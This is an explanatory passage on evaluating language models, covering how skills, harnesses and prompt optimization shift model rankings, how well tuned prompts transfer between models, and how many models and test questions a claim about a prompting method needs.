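Another solution is to give the executor finished code, so that it doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and tested programs for a simulated robot. Three of the programs succeeded in 148 of 150 trials with no model involved, and in 147 of 150 when a cheap DeepSeek model read the programs' descriptions and called them. The DeepSeek model's ability hardly mattered because the programs carried out the steps. But only 7 of Opus's 20 attempts to produce such a program passed the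 final test, which required 95% success and no unsafe movements.

### The harness changes how well a model uses skills

Han, Xu and colleagues ran the same eight models under Claude Code and Codex, on 177 tasks with 79 skills. The agents saw only names and descriptions at first. The table shows how often four of the models opened the right skill, and what share of its requirements they met after opening it:

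| Model | Opened, Claude Code | Opened, Codex | Met, Claude Code | Met, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% | 63% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 68% | 59% | 30% |

GLM-5.1 opened the right skill less than half as often under Claude Code as under Codex, but when it did open the skill, it met as many requirements as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score under Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best under Codex. Part of the difference between Claude Code and Codex may come from their turn limits, which were 120 and 80 respectively.

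In a separate comparison under Codex, Han, Xu and colleagues gave models the full text of the skill from the start. Models that had often left skills unopened used them much more, but how well they followed a skill after opening it hardly changed. Work2Skill and the study by Yang and colleagues also supplied the full text, so their results exclude a common failure in practice, where the model never opens the skill.

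### Agreement across 18 executors

The broadest comparison, *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers results for 18 executors on 87 tasks, each with its own skill or skills. An executor is a model combined with a harness, so Opus 4.7 counts once under Claude Code and once under OpenHands, an open-source harness. Each executor attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. The difference between the two pass rates is the skills' gain on that task.

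Han, Li and colleagues measured whether the tasks that gain more with one executor also gain more with another. They took all pairs of tasks whose gains differed by at least a third for both executors. Concordance is the share of those pairs in which the same task gained more with both executors. It is 1 when the two orders match completely and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

The 18 executors form 153 pairs, with an average concordance of 0.724. Concordance was above 0.7 for 103 of the pairs. It was highest, at 0.956, between GPT-5.5 under Codex and Opus 4.8 under OpenHands, and lowest, at 0.385, between GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.3, both under OpenHands. For Opus 4.7, the concordance between its two harnesses was 0.931.

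Most executors broadly agree on which tasks skills help more, but concordance doesn't measure whether skills help at all. Suppose skills change one executor's pass rate by +100 points on task A and +33 on task B, and another's by 0 and −67. Both executors have the better result on A, so this counts as agreement, even though the skills harmed the second executor on B. Leaving out pairs with small differences also removes the cases on which executors are most likely to disagree. Some of the agreement may also come from tasks that every executor already solves without skills, where none of them can improve.

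The measure also compares gains across tasks, not across different skills for the same task. Two executors could show the same pattern of gains, such as larger gains on spreadsheet tasks than on planning tasks, and still need different versions of the spreadsheet skill.

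## How prompt optimization changes the ranking of models

Most public leaderboards give every model the same prompt. If tuning the prompt helps some models more than others, the top model on the leaderboard may not be the best one for a user who tunes a prompt for each model. On Lesort and colleagues' chess puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite outscored two models after tuning that had scored higher than it before. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on other tasks and concluded that anyone choosing a model for an application should tune each model's prompt before comparing them.

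### Five models on eight datasets

Sadjoli and colleagues, from the software company SAP and Stanford University, compared five models from 2024, whose names they withheld for confidentiality. Models A, B and C are closed. Models D and E are open and have 8 billion and 123 billion parameters, respectively.

They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K's maths problems, OpenbookQA's science questions and five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The other five datasets came from company work. In these, the models routed queries to a digital assistant, answered questions about product documentation, advised customers as a consultant, turned requests into structured database queries, and extracted data from delivery notes.

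Sadjoli and colleagues first tested every model with the same prompt. They then used TextGrad to tune the instructions for each model separately, with GPT-4o as the reflector. On the public benchmarks, they also used MIPRO to tune instructions and examples together.

They compared the rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's tau (τ), which counts pairs of models. On the delivery notes, the order from best to worst was D, C, E, A, B with the shared prompt and D, B, C, E, A with the tuned ones. Five models form ten pairs. Seven pairs kept their order, and three reversed because B moved ahead of C, E and A. So

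τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40.

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Tied scores require a small correction. These are the results for tuned instructions, with the leader's score in brackets:

| Dataset | Test items | Leader, shared prompt | Leader, tuned prompts | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
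| GSM8K | 300 | B (85.0) | D (93.0) | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | C (97.4) | B (97.2) | −0.11 |
| MMLU | 833 | C (86.0) | B | 0.40 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 56 | C (66.2) | E (72.6) | 0.00 |
| Assistant routing | 158 | B and C (88.6) | B (89.2) | 0.95 |
| Product documentation | 61 | A and D (77.0) | A (82.4) | 0.53 |
| Consultancy | 74 | C (68.2) | E (71.3) | −0.40 |
| Delivery notes | 96 | D (76.9) | D (79.4) | 0.40 |

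The average τ was 0.23. The top-ranked model changed on five datasets: GSM8K, OpenbookQA, MMLU, Text-to-SQL and Consultancy. For tuned instructions with examples, the average τ over the three public benchmarks was 0.36, and the top-ranked model changed on GSM8K and OpenbookQA.

The table has no tuned score for MMLU because the paper's own table repeats the GSM8K figures in the place of the MMLU ones. Those figures give a τ of 0.20, but the paper reports 0.40, so the MMLU result can't be checked.

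### How much of the reordering is chance?

The low τ of 0.23 may be partly due to chance rather than tuning, because some of the original rankings rested on small differences in score. On GSM8K, the best and worst models with the shared prompt were 13 problems apart out of 300, or about 1.4 standard errors. A fresh set of 300 problems could easily have produced a different order without any tuning. With five models, τ is also a coarse measure, since a single reversed pair lowers it by 0.2.

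OpenbookQA has the same problem at the top of the scale. Four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% with the shared prompt, and tuning changed each of those four scores by at most 1.6 points. Model C led by five questions out of 500 before tuning, and Model B led by two afterward.

Sadjoli and colleagues list as a limitation that they ran each search only once, so it is unknown how much the tuned ranking would vary between searches. In the company datasets, all 56 database requests served as the test set, and the training and validation examples came from the same 56, so the tuned prompts may contain answers to the test. On the product documentation and consultancy datasets, GPT-4o both revised the prompts and graded the answers, which may have favoured prompts that match GPT-4o's biases.

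A few changes are far too large to be due to chance. Model B's score on delivery notes rose from 24.6 to 73.1. With the shared prompt, the model had returned empty values for fields it should have filled in. Model A's score on OpenbookQA rose from 66.4% to 96.8%, and Model D solved 35 more GSM8K problems.

At least part of Model D's gain came from how the program scored answers. In one reply, D correctly concluded that "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", but the program took the last number, 10, as the answer and marked it wrong. The tuned prompt told D to put the answer at the end. D may therefore have risen to first place on GSM8K more because its answer format changed than because its arithmetic improved.

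A better shared prompt sometimes fixed such problems without a separate prompt for each model. When Sadjoli and colleagues added randomly chosen examples to the shared prompt, model D scored 92.0% on GSM8K and model A scored 97.4% on OpenbookQA, about the same as with their tuned instructions. The change removed much of the distortion that the original shared prompt had caused in the ranking.

### A later test with six models

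In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test at Stanford. They combined HELM, Stanford's public benchmarking system, with DSPy, a toolkit for building and tuning prompts. The models and most of the benchmarks differ from those in the smaller study, so this isn't an exact replication, and the two studies share an author.

They ran six models on seven benchmarks of 308 to 1,000 questions, four of them medical. HELM's baseline prompt asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. They compared it with the same instruction in DSPy's format, a step-by-step prompt, and two optimizers, one that selects worked examples and MIPROv2. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent:

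| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

Prompt optimization improved all six models in the study by Aali and colleagues but left their overall order unchanged. Rankings did shift on five of the seven individual benchmarks, as Aali and colleagues emphasize. Their scores give an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 across the seven, with 13 of 105 model pairs reversed. In the SAP and Stanford study, 29 of 80 pairs reversed.

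The leader changed on only two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patient notes, Claude moved from 13 points behind to 0.6 ahead. Both final leads could be due to chance, but closing the 13-point gap is a substantial change.

Both studies found that the prompt can change a ranking, but the later one, by Aali and colleagues, found much less reordering. Its models' scores were further apart to begin with, and most of its tests were larger, so fewer pairs could swap places by luck. However, Aali and colleagues also ran each search only once, and they picked each model's best method after seeing the test scores, which slightly inflates the gains.

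Asking for step-by-step reasoning accounted for most of the average improvement. The two optimizers raised the average over all models only from 66.2% to 66.3%. The small Qwen model gained the most from the optimizers. On GSM8K it rose from last place to second and was involved in four of the five ranking reversals.

### A shared prompt or a tuned one?

According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's designers chose simple shared prompts to encourage models that work through a general interface and need no "model-specific incantations". People who type ordinary requests into a chatbot won't run an optimizer first, so a model that needs elaborate wording is less useful to them. Giving every model the same prompts also makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat.

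By contrast, a company that will send millions of similar requests can spend a few dollars on tuning each candidate model, so it needs to know how well the models do afterwards. Sadjoli and colleagues make this argument for tuning. If the company relies on a shared-prompt ranking, it may reject a model over a formatting error that it could have fixed in an afternoon.

But a tuned score depends on the optimizer as well as the model. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA:

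| Model | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| o3 Mini | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 63.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points with MIPROv2's prompts but lost to it by 3.7 with GEPA's. Qwen and Llama also swapped places, with a 12.1-point gap in one direction becoming an 8.3-point gap in the other. The optimizers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions on this benchmark, so running the same optimizer again might also have changed the order.

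*DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, proposed stating these conditions openly. A comparison of models on GSM8K would then specify the program and tuning strategy used. That makes the result reproducible, though someone still has to choose the strategy and the budget. Giving every model the same number of trials is one reasonable rule, but it favours models for which good prompts are easy to find.

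A shared prompt also biases the comparison if it was developed on one of the models being compared. In Karpo and Chernodub's grammar study, for example, giving every model the prompt tuned on Gemini 3 Flash would have widened Gemini's lead over Qwen3-8B from 6.7 points to 35.4.

Even an untuned prompt can suit one kind of model. HELM's baseline prompt didn't ask for reasoning, which affected o3 Mini less because it is a reasoning model and worked through the calculations anyway, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. On MedCalc-Bench, the step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3 Mini's score barely changed, from 34.0% to 34.2%.

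Letting developers choose their own prompts creates another problem, because some will search harder than others for a good one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard that lets contributors supply their own prompts for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. In simulations, a model's rank changed noticeably when it used its best-scoring prompt and its rivals used their defaults.

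Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report each model's scores under several prompts. Readers could then see whether a model leads under all of them or only one. A company could look at the scores for the prompt that best matches how it will use the model, whether that is a shared plain prompt, a shared step-by-step prompt or a tuned prompt, though none of these would give the single correct ranking.

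### When people adapt their own prompts

People also change their prompts when they get a better model, even without an optimizer. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (*Information Systems Research*), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much this contributes to the benefit of an upgrade. In their two experiments, 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Both are image generators, so the results may not carry over to language models.

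The participants didn't know which model they were using. In one experiment, they tried to reproduce a given picture, and a program measured how closely their images matched it. In the other, they designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model judged pairs of logos, and Jahani and colleagues converted its choices into a quality score. Everyone had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts and could earn a bonus for a high score.

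To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts again on DALL-E 3. This gives two differences:

- **model's part** = DALL-E 3's score with the DALL-E 2 group's prompts − DALL-E 2's score with those same prompts
- **prompts' part** = DALL-E 3's score with the DALL-E 3 group's prompts − DALL-E 3's score with the DALL-E 2 group's prompts

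The prompts' part is the transfer gap with its sign reversed, except that people did the tuning.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from the upgrade | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model's part | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (92.7%) |
| Prompts' part | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7.2%) |

The two tasks use different scales, so only the percentages are comparable. On the copying task, someone who upgraded but kept writing the old kind of prompt would have gotten about half the benefit. On the logo task, they would have gotten nearly all of it, and the small shortfall could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

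The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts about 24% longer on both tasks. For copying, more detail brings the image closer to a fixed target. A logo has no such target, and DALL-E 3 could apparently make a good one from a shorter description. This explanation by task type is plausible, but the experiments included only one task of each type and measured quality differently.

The estimate of "about half" is also imprecise. On the copying task, the p-value of 0.024 for the part of the gain due to prompts implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain.

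The split of the gain between model and prompts also depends on changing the model first. The DALL-E 3 group's prompts helped on DALL-E 3 but brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so if the prompts had been changed first, almost the whole gain would have been attributed to the model. Changing the model first is still the relevant order for someone deciding whether to revise old prompts after an upgrade.

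Automatic rewriting was a poor substitute for people's own changes. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. This removed 58% of the benefit of the upgrade on the copying task, apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target picture. It made no significant difference on logos. GPT-4's rewriting wasn't designed for either task, unlike the rewriting in PromptBridge.

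### Tuning in capability tests

Evaluators who test what a model can do face the same choice between shared and tuned prompts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), its official guidance for outside evaluators, addresses this choice. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

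According to the guidance, evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also give every model the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. They should do so when testing one particular prompt. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to it, because a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do".

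An untuned prompt can understate a model's ability. The model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, as Model D did with its 91 trees. It may also misinterpret the task, refuse it, or answer without the reasoning the task requires, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the medical calculations. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks an ability, and even a tuned score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

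Tuning a prompt can also overstate a model's ability if the evaluator tunes and tests on the same questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

This protects against overfitting, but it makes small tests much less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave 40 to 60 for the final score. With 50 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the test could not rank models a few points apart. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

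Underestimating a model's ability matters most when that ability is dangerous, because a malicious user may find a better prompt than the evaluator did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tries to bring out a model's full ability when testing for risks such as cyberattacks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers tools and the control loops around agents as well as prompts, and describes current methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". The protocol gives no figures for this, but poor transfer is a reason to repeat the tuning for each model instead of reusing what worked on the last one. AISI also considers how skilled different attackers are, since a novice with a plain prompt and an expert with a custom harness would get different results from the same model.

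NAAIMES does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. In the skill tests by Han, Xu and colleagues, which model came first also depended on the harness, so using one harness for all models has the same drawback as using one prompt.

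## How many models a claim about a prompting method needs

Researchers who study prompting usually make one of three kinds of claim. The narrowest is that a particular prompt helps a particular model. A broader claim is that a method, such as GEPA, finds good prompts for many models, and the broadest is that one method beats another in general. Researchers often collect evidence for a narrow claim but state a broad one.

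| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This prompt helps this model | The model's scores with the prompt and with the baseline prompt, on enough questions that played no part in writing it |
| This method finds good prompts for many models | A separate search on each of many models, compared with that model's own baseline |
| This method beats that one | Searches with both methods on many models and tasks, from the same starting prompt and with the same budget |

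Poor transfer is a good reason not to reuse a prompt, but it is little evidence against the method that produced it. The method can still work on many models, because people can rerun it on each one. In Karpo and Chernodub's grammar study, Gemini's prompt did badly on Qwen3-8B, yet tuning the prompt separately for each model raised all four models' scores on the development sentences.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) compares techniques only on GPT-4o-mini, as a "representative" model. Using one model keeps differences between models out of the comparison, but it can't show that GPT-4o-mini represents other models.

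### Do optimizers help strong models?

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, ran three optimizers on two large models. EvoPrompt breeds new prompts from old ones, ProTeGi revises a prompt using written criticism, and BPO is a small model trained to rewrite prompts. The table shows the gain in points, averaged over the three optimizers:

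| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sorting news by topic | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Summarizing chats | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Simplifying sentences | +0.5 | +1.3 |

Scores rose in 20 of the 24 combinations of optimizer, model and task, but hardly any of the gains would matter to a user. On film reviews, half a point is two or three of the 500 test questions. Gemini's score before optimization varied by two points between the three optimizers' tests, which is more than any optimizer added.

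Zhou and colleagues suspected that size was the reason, so they ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest model improved by 12% relative to its baseline and the largest Qwen model by 5.9%, compared with 1.1% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. They call this "inverse scaling". However, the Qwen models all belong to one family, and the optimizer made only slight changes. For summaries, it turned "Please summarize the main context" into a request for a clear and concise summary without redundant information, which a large model would probably produce anyway. The results are good evidence that light rewording does little for large models, but GEPA writes pages of rules, which could have a different effect.

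Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two recent reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a skill file and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a set of selection questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the reflector for both. They ran separate searches for each model and tested the results on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition problems from MATH-500:

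| Model and test | One-line baseline | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged. For DeepSeek, SkillOpt's one accepted edit added an instruction to include qualifiers, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Longer answers match the reference less closely, and the score fell by six points.

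GEPA's gains on MATH-500 are large and statistically clear on both models. Giummarra and colleagues examined the changes for DeepSeek, which went from wrong to right on 18 problems and from right to wrong on 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of tokens before answering. In the other 6, the scoring program had rejected a mathematically correct answer because of its form. They found no case in which GEPA's prompt had clearly corrected the mathematics. The prompt usefully helped DeepSeek finish and format its answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that GEPA improves mathematical reasoning.

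They suggest that optimization works best when the feedback points clearly to a rule that can go in the prompt, such as "give exact values, not decimals". This is plausible, but the two tests also differed in search budget and number of selection questions.

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimization methods on four tasks, running each method three times per task. Each run could try about 100 prompts and used 20 training questions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 optimized prompts scored below the baseline.

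The coin-flip description leaves out a large difference between tasks. On HelpSteer2, which requires ratings in a set format, all six methods improved Haiku's average score, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 searches on that task succeeded, about two thirds of the searches on the other three tasks lowered the score. Haiku could produce the required format but didn't by default, which gave the optimizers something to fix.

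On Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods helped on HelpSteer2, but four helped on another task, Feedback-Bench, compared with one on Haiku. Someone who tested only on Haiku would have chosen the wrong task to optimize for Nova Lite.

### Which edits help on which tasks

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines the individual edits that optimizers make rather than comparing finished prompts. Gong and Wen collected search logs from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs of prompts from before and after an edit, all from MIPROv2. As a rougher check, they used another 17,708 pairs from the other two optimizers.

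For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy with the change after edits of other kinds. Optimizers may add certain instructions mainly when a prompt is already failing, which would bias a simple comparison. Gong and Wen therefore gave more weight to edits of a kind that optimizers rarely made to similar prompts. Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests:

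| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds redundant or irrelevant text | Step-by-step manipulation of words or lists | −6.0 points |
| Asks the model to monitor its reasoning | Step-by-step manipulation of words or lists | +6.2 |
| Adds commands such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Asks for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 |

The result for brevity makes sense, since a model told to be brief may skip steps it needs. The mathematics result is less certain. Before weighting, accuracy with such commands was 27.7 points lower on the MultiArith dataset but only 1.9 points lower on GSM8K. The models already solved about 97% of the mathematics problems on average, so an edit had far more room to lower the score than to raise it.

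Gong and Wen describe these only as associations, because optimizers often change several things at once. They also pooled the five models, which could hide opposite effects in different models. To test whether the commands cause the harm, researchers would have to add them to otherwise identical prompts and measure the effect on each model.

### Retesting well-known techniques

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five published findings about prompts on six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They chose 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked the questions by hand for errors.

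Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not change accuracy on average. Giving the model an expert role and making an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career", each raised accuracy by about one point. Telling the model that the user was poorly educated, which earlier work had linked to worse answers, lowered accuracy by about one point. None of these differences was significant overall.

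The fifth technique, repeating the question, significantly helped Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B but none of the other four models. Its inventors had reported gains on GPT-3.5, one of those four.

A later, larger test seems to contradict the result for step-by-step reasoning. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 4.4 points on eight models without built-in reasoning, and four similar requests added 3.9 to 4.7. None of these requests made a significant difference on four reasoning models.

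Differences between the baseline prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Preet and colleagues' baseline asked for only the answer letter, which discourages a model from working through the question. Vaugrante and colleagues let the models write freely before a marked final answer, and many newer models reason at length when they can. The same request can therefore add four points or nothing, depending on what the baseline prompt allowed.

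The scoring method also affects measured accuracy. Some prompts led models to write and answer practice questions before answering the real one. When Preet and colleagues scored the first answer in the reply instead of the last, one technique's measured accuracy changed by more than 30 points.

Even a carefully worded claim may not hold on other models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) limits its claim to "a range of models and benchmarks, when not using reasoning". When Preet and colleagues tested eight models without reasoning, repeating the prompt lowered accuracy by about one point.

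### Why more questions can't replace more models

Testing more problems would have made Khan's maths results more reliable, but it could not have shown how a prompt affects an untested model.

Suppose the true gain from a method varies between models with a standard deviation of s_between, and the limited number of test questions adds an error of s_within to each measured gain. If a study tests M models, chosen independently from those the claim covers, the average gain has a standard error of

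√((s_between² + s_within²) / M).

The table uses realistic values for the spread between models (3 points) and the sampling error (1.5 points). In the chess study, the standard deviation of gains across seven models was about 2.8 points for SIMBA, though only 0.9 for GEPA. A test of 500 questions has a sampling error of about 1.4 points if one prompt succeeds where the other fails on 10% of the questions.

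| Models | Test questions | Standard error | 95% interval around the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Limited | 1.9 | ±8.3 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 1.7 | ±7.5 |
| 6 | Limited | 1.4 | ±3.5 |
| 12 | Limited | 1.0 | ±2.1 |

The intervals for three models are so wide because the researchers must also estimate the spread between models, and three models give little information about it. With an average gain of five points on three models, they couldn't rule out that the method has no effect on average.

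If a method helps all three models in a test, it could still help as few as 37% of models in general, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If it helps all twelve models in a test, the same calculation gives 78%.

Models from one vendor often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent. Suppose half of the variance between models comes from differences between vendors. Twelve models from four vendors, three from each, give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 1.0, about the same as seven independent models. Twelve models from a single vendor give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than with three models from three vendors. Preet and colleagues' eight non-reasoning models came from only three vendors: Meta, Mistral and IBM.

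*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies a 1973 argument by the psychologist Herbert Clark to language models. If an experimenter shows that people do better on one list of nouns than on one list of verbs, the result may hold only for those words. Clark called it a fallacy to treat such a sample as the whole language. Likewise, Preet and colleagues obtained p-values below one in a million by treating 80 combinations of model and dataset as separate observations. The step-by-step request helped on those combinations, but they included only eight models, so the result may not hold for others.

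An analysis can treat models as fixed or random. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats them as fixed, which suits a comparison of those particular models. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) treats them as a random sample to find product-recommendation prompts that work regardless of the model. Treating models as random suits a general claim, but it doesn't make up for having a small sample of them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats its six models as random, and reports that its estimate of the variation between them is very imprecise.

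There is no universal minimum. A claim about one model needs only that model. For estimating a method's average gain, ten to twelve models is a sensible number if the gain varies as much as in the example. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models for a different problem, measuring how well two benchmarks agree.

### Why the winning prompt needs a fresh test

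Suppose an optimizer compares ten equally good prompts, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points better than it is. With a hundred prompts, it will look about 3.8 points better. This advantage disappears on new questions because it came from luck on the old ones.

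Giummarra and colleagues simulated this effect for their searches on DeepSeek. SkillOpt checked 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems. Even if none had been better than the starting skill, the best would typically have appeared to gain 6.2 points. SkillOpt gained 6.0 points, of which only 0.4 remained on the test. GEPA checked three candidates on 100 problems, where luck would typically produce a gain of 1.9 points. It gained 6.0 points on a combined score of accuracy and format, of which 4.4 remained on the test.

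A gain on the selection questions can disappear on the test for reasons other than luck. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt's score rose by 15.6 points on the selection questions, far more than luck would usually produce, but fell by 3.2 on the test. The search started from a score of 62.0, while the one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the test, so the edit may have fixed a problem that arose only in the search.

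*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a good test of one model. The researchers used GEPA to tune a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. They tested it on 500 questions covering 254 topics, none of which appeared in the search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt raised the agent's score by 0.202 on the 24 selection questions but by only 0.079 on the test. Two more searches with different random choices also produced significant gains, and the three gains averaged 0.107.

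Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were facts copied from the training questions. Lumer and colleagues checked whether this copying explained the gap, but the copied answers did not raise the score even on the training questions. They attribute the gap to choosing between prompts on only 24 questions with an unreliable automatic judge. Their evidence that the prompt helps GPT-5.4 is strong, but they would need to run the search on other models to show that the method works in general.

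Researchers can also introduce this bias when they report their results. The paper that introduced emotional prompts claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that it had focused on the best of 11 emotional sentences. The average improvement across all 11 was 4.4% on the same group of tasks.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a team has invented an optimizer and wants to claim that it finds good prompts for many models and beats GEPA. It could test this as follows:

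1. **Choose twelve models from six vendors,** one cheap and one expensive from each. Record the exact versions and reasoning settings. Under the assumptions above, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for the average gain.
2. **Divide the questions into three parts,** for writing prompts, choosing between them and the final test. Keep related questions in the same part, and use 500 for the test. Nobody looks at the test scores until the team has chosen every prompt.
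3. **Treat GEPA fairly.** Both optimizers get the same starting prompt, reflector and number of trials. The team should spend as much effort on GEPA's settings as on its own.
4. **Include a good handwritten prompt.** *MAGE* (2026) reports that well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimizer of GEPA's general type when only 30 training examples were available.
5. **Run each search three times on each model.** *ESPO* (2026) did this for its own optimizer on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported leads of 0.8 and 1.3 points as ties, because they were within one standard deviation.
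6. **Fill in the full transfer matrix.** For each optimizer and source model, take the prompt with the best score on the selection questions and run it on all twelve models. This gives 144 scores per optimizer, including 132 transfers.
7. **Report every model's result,** including losses, and then the average with an interval that treats vendors or models as the sample, instead of individual questions.

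If the claim covers several tasks, the plan should too, because an average over tasks has the same problem as an average over models. Testing more models can't show that a method that works for mathematics also works for summaries.

The conclusion should match the results. A team might write: "On this mathematics test, our method raised the accuracy of ten of twelve models released in 2026, by four points on average. We found no clear difference from GEPA. Most prompts lost accuracy when moved to another vendor's model." This would support using the method on similar models, but not reusing its prompts on another vendor's models or preferring it to GEPA.

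### A smaller design

Most teams would object to the cost of the full plan. Suppose each search makes 3,240 calls to the executor and 40 to the reflector, as in the earlier cost example, and that executor calls average half a cent each and reflector calls five cents. For one task, the plan needs 72 searches and about 413,000 executor calls in all, and costs about $2,200. If the executors were reasoning models at two cents per call, it would cost about $8,400.

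A smaller version could use six models from six vendors, with one search per optimizer on each. For a fixed number of searches, using different models gives a better estimate of the average gain than repeating searches on a few, because it averages out both the luck of the search and the differences between models. Two extra searches per optimizer on one of the models would give a rough idea of how much luck affects the results.

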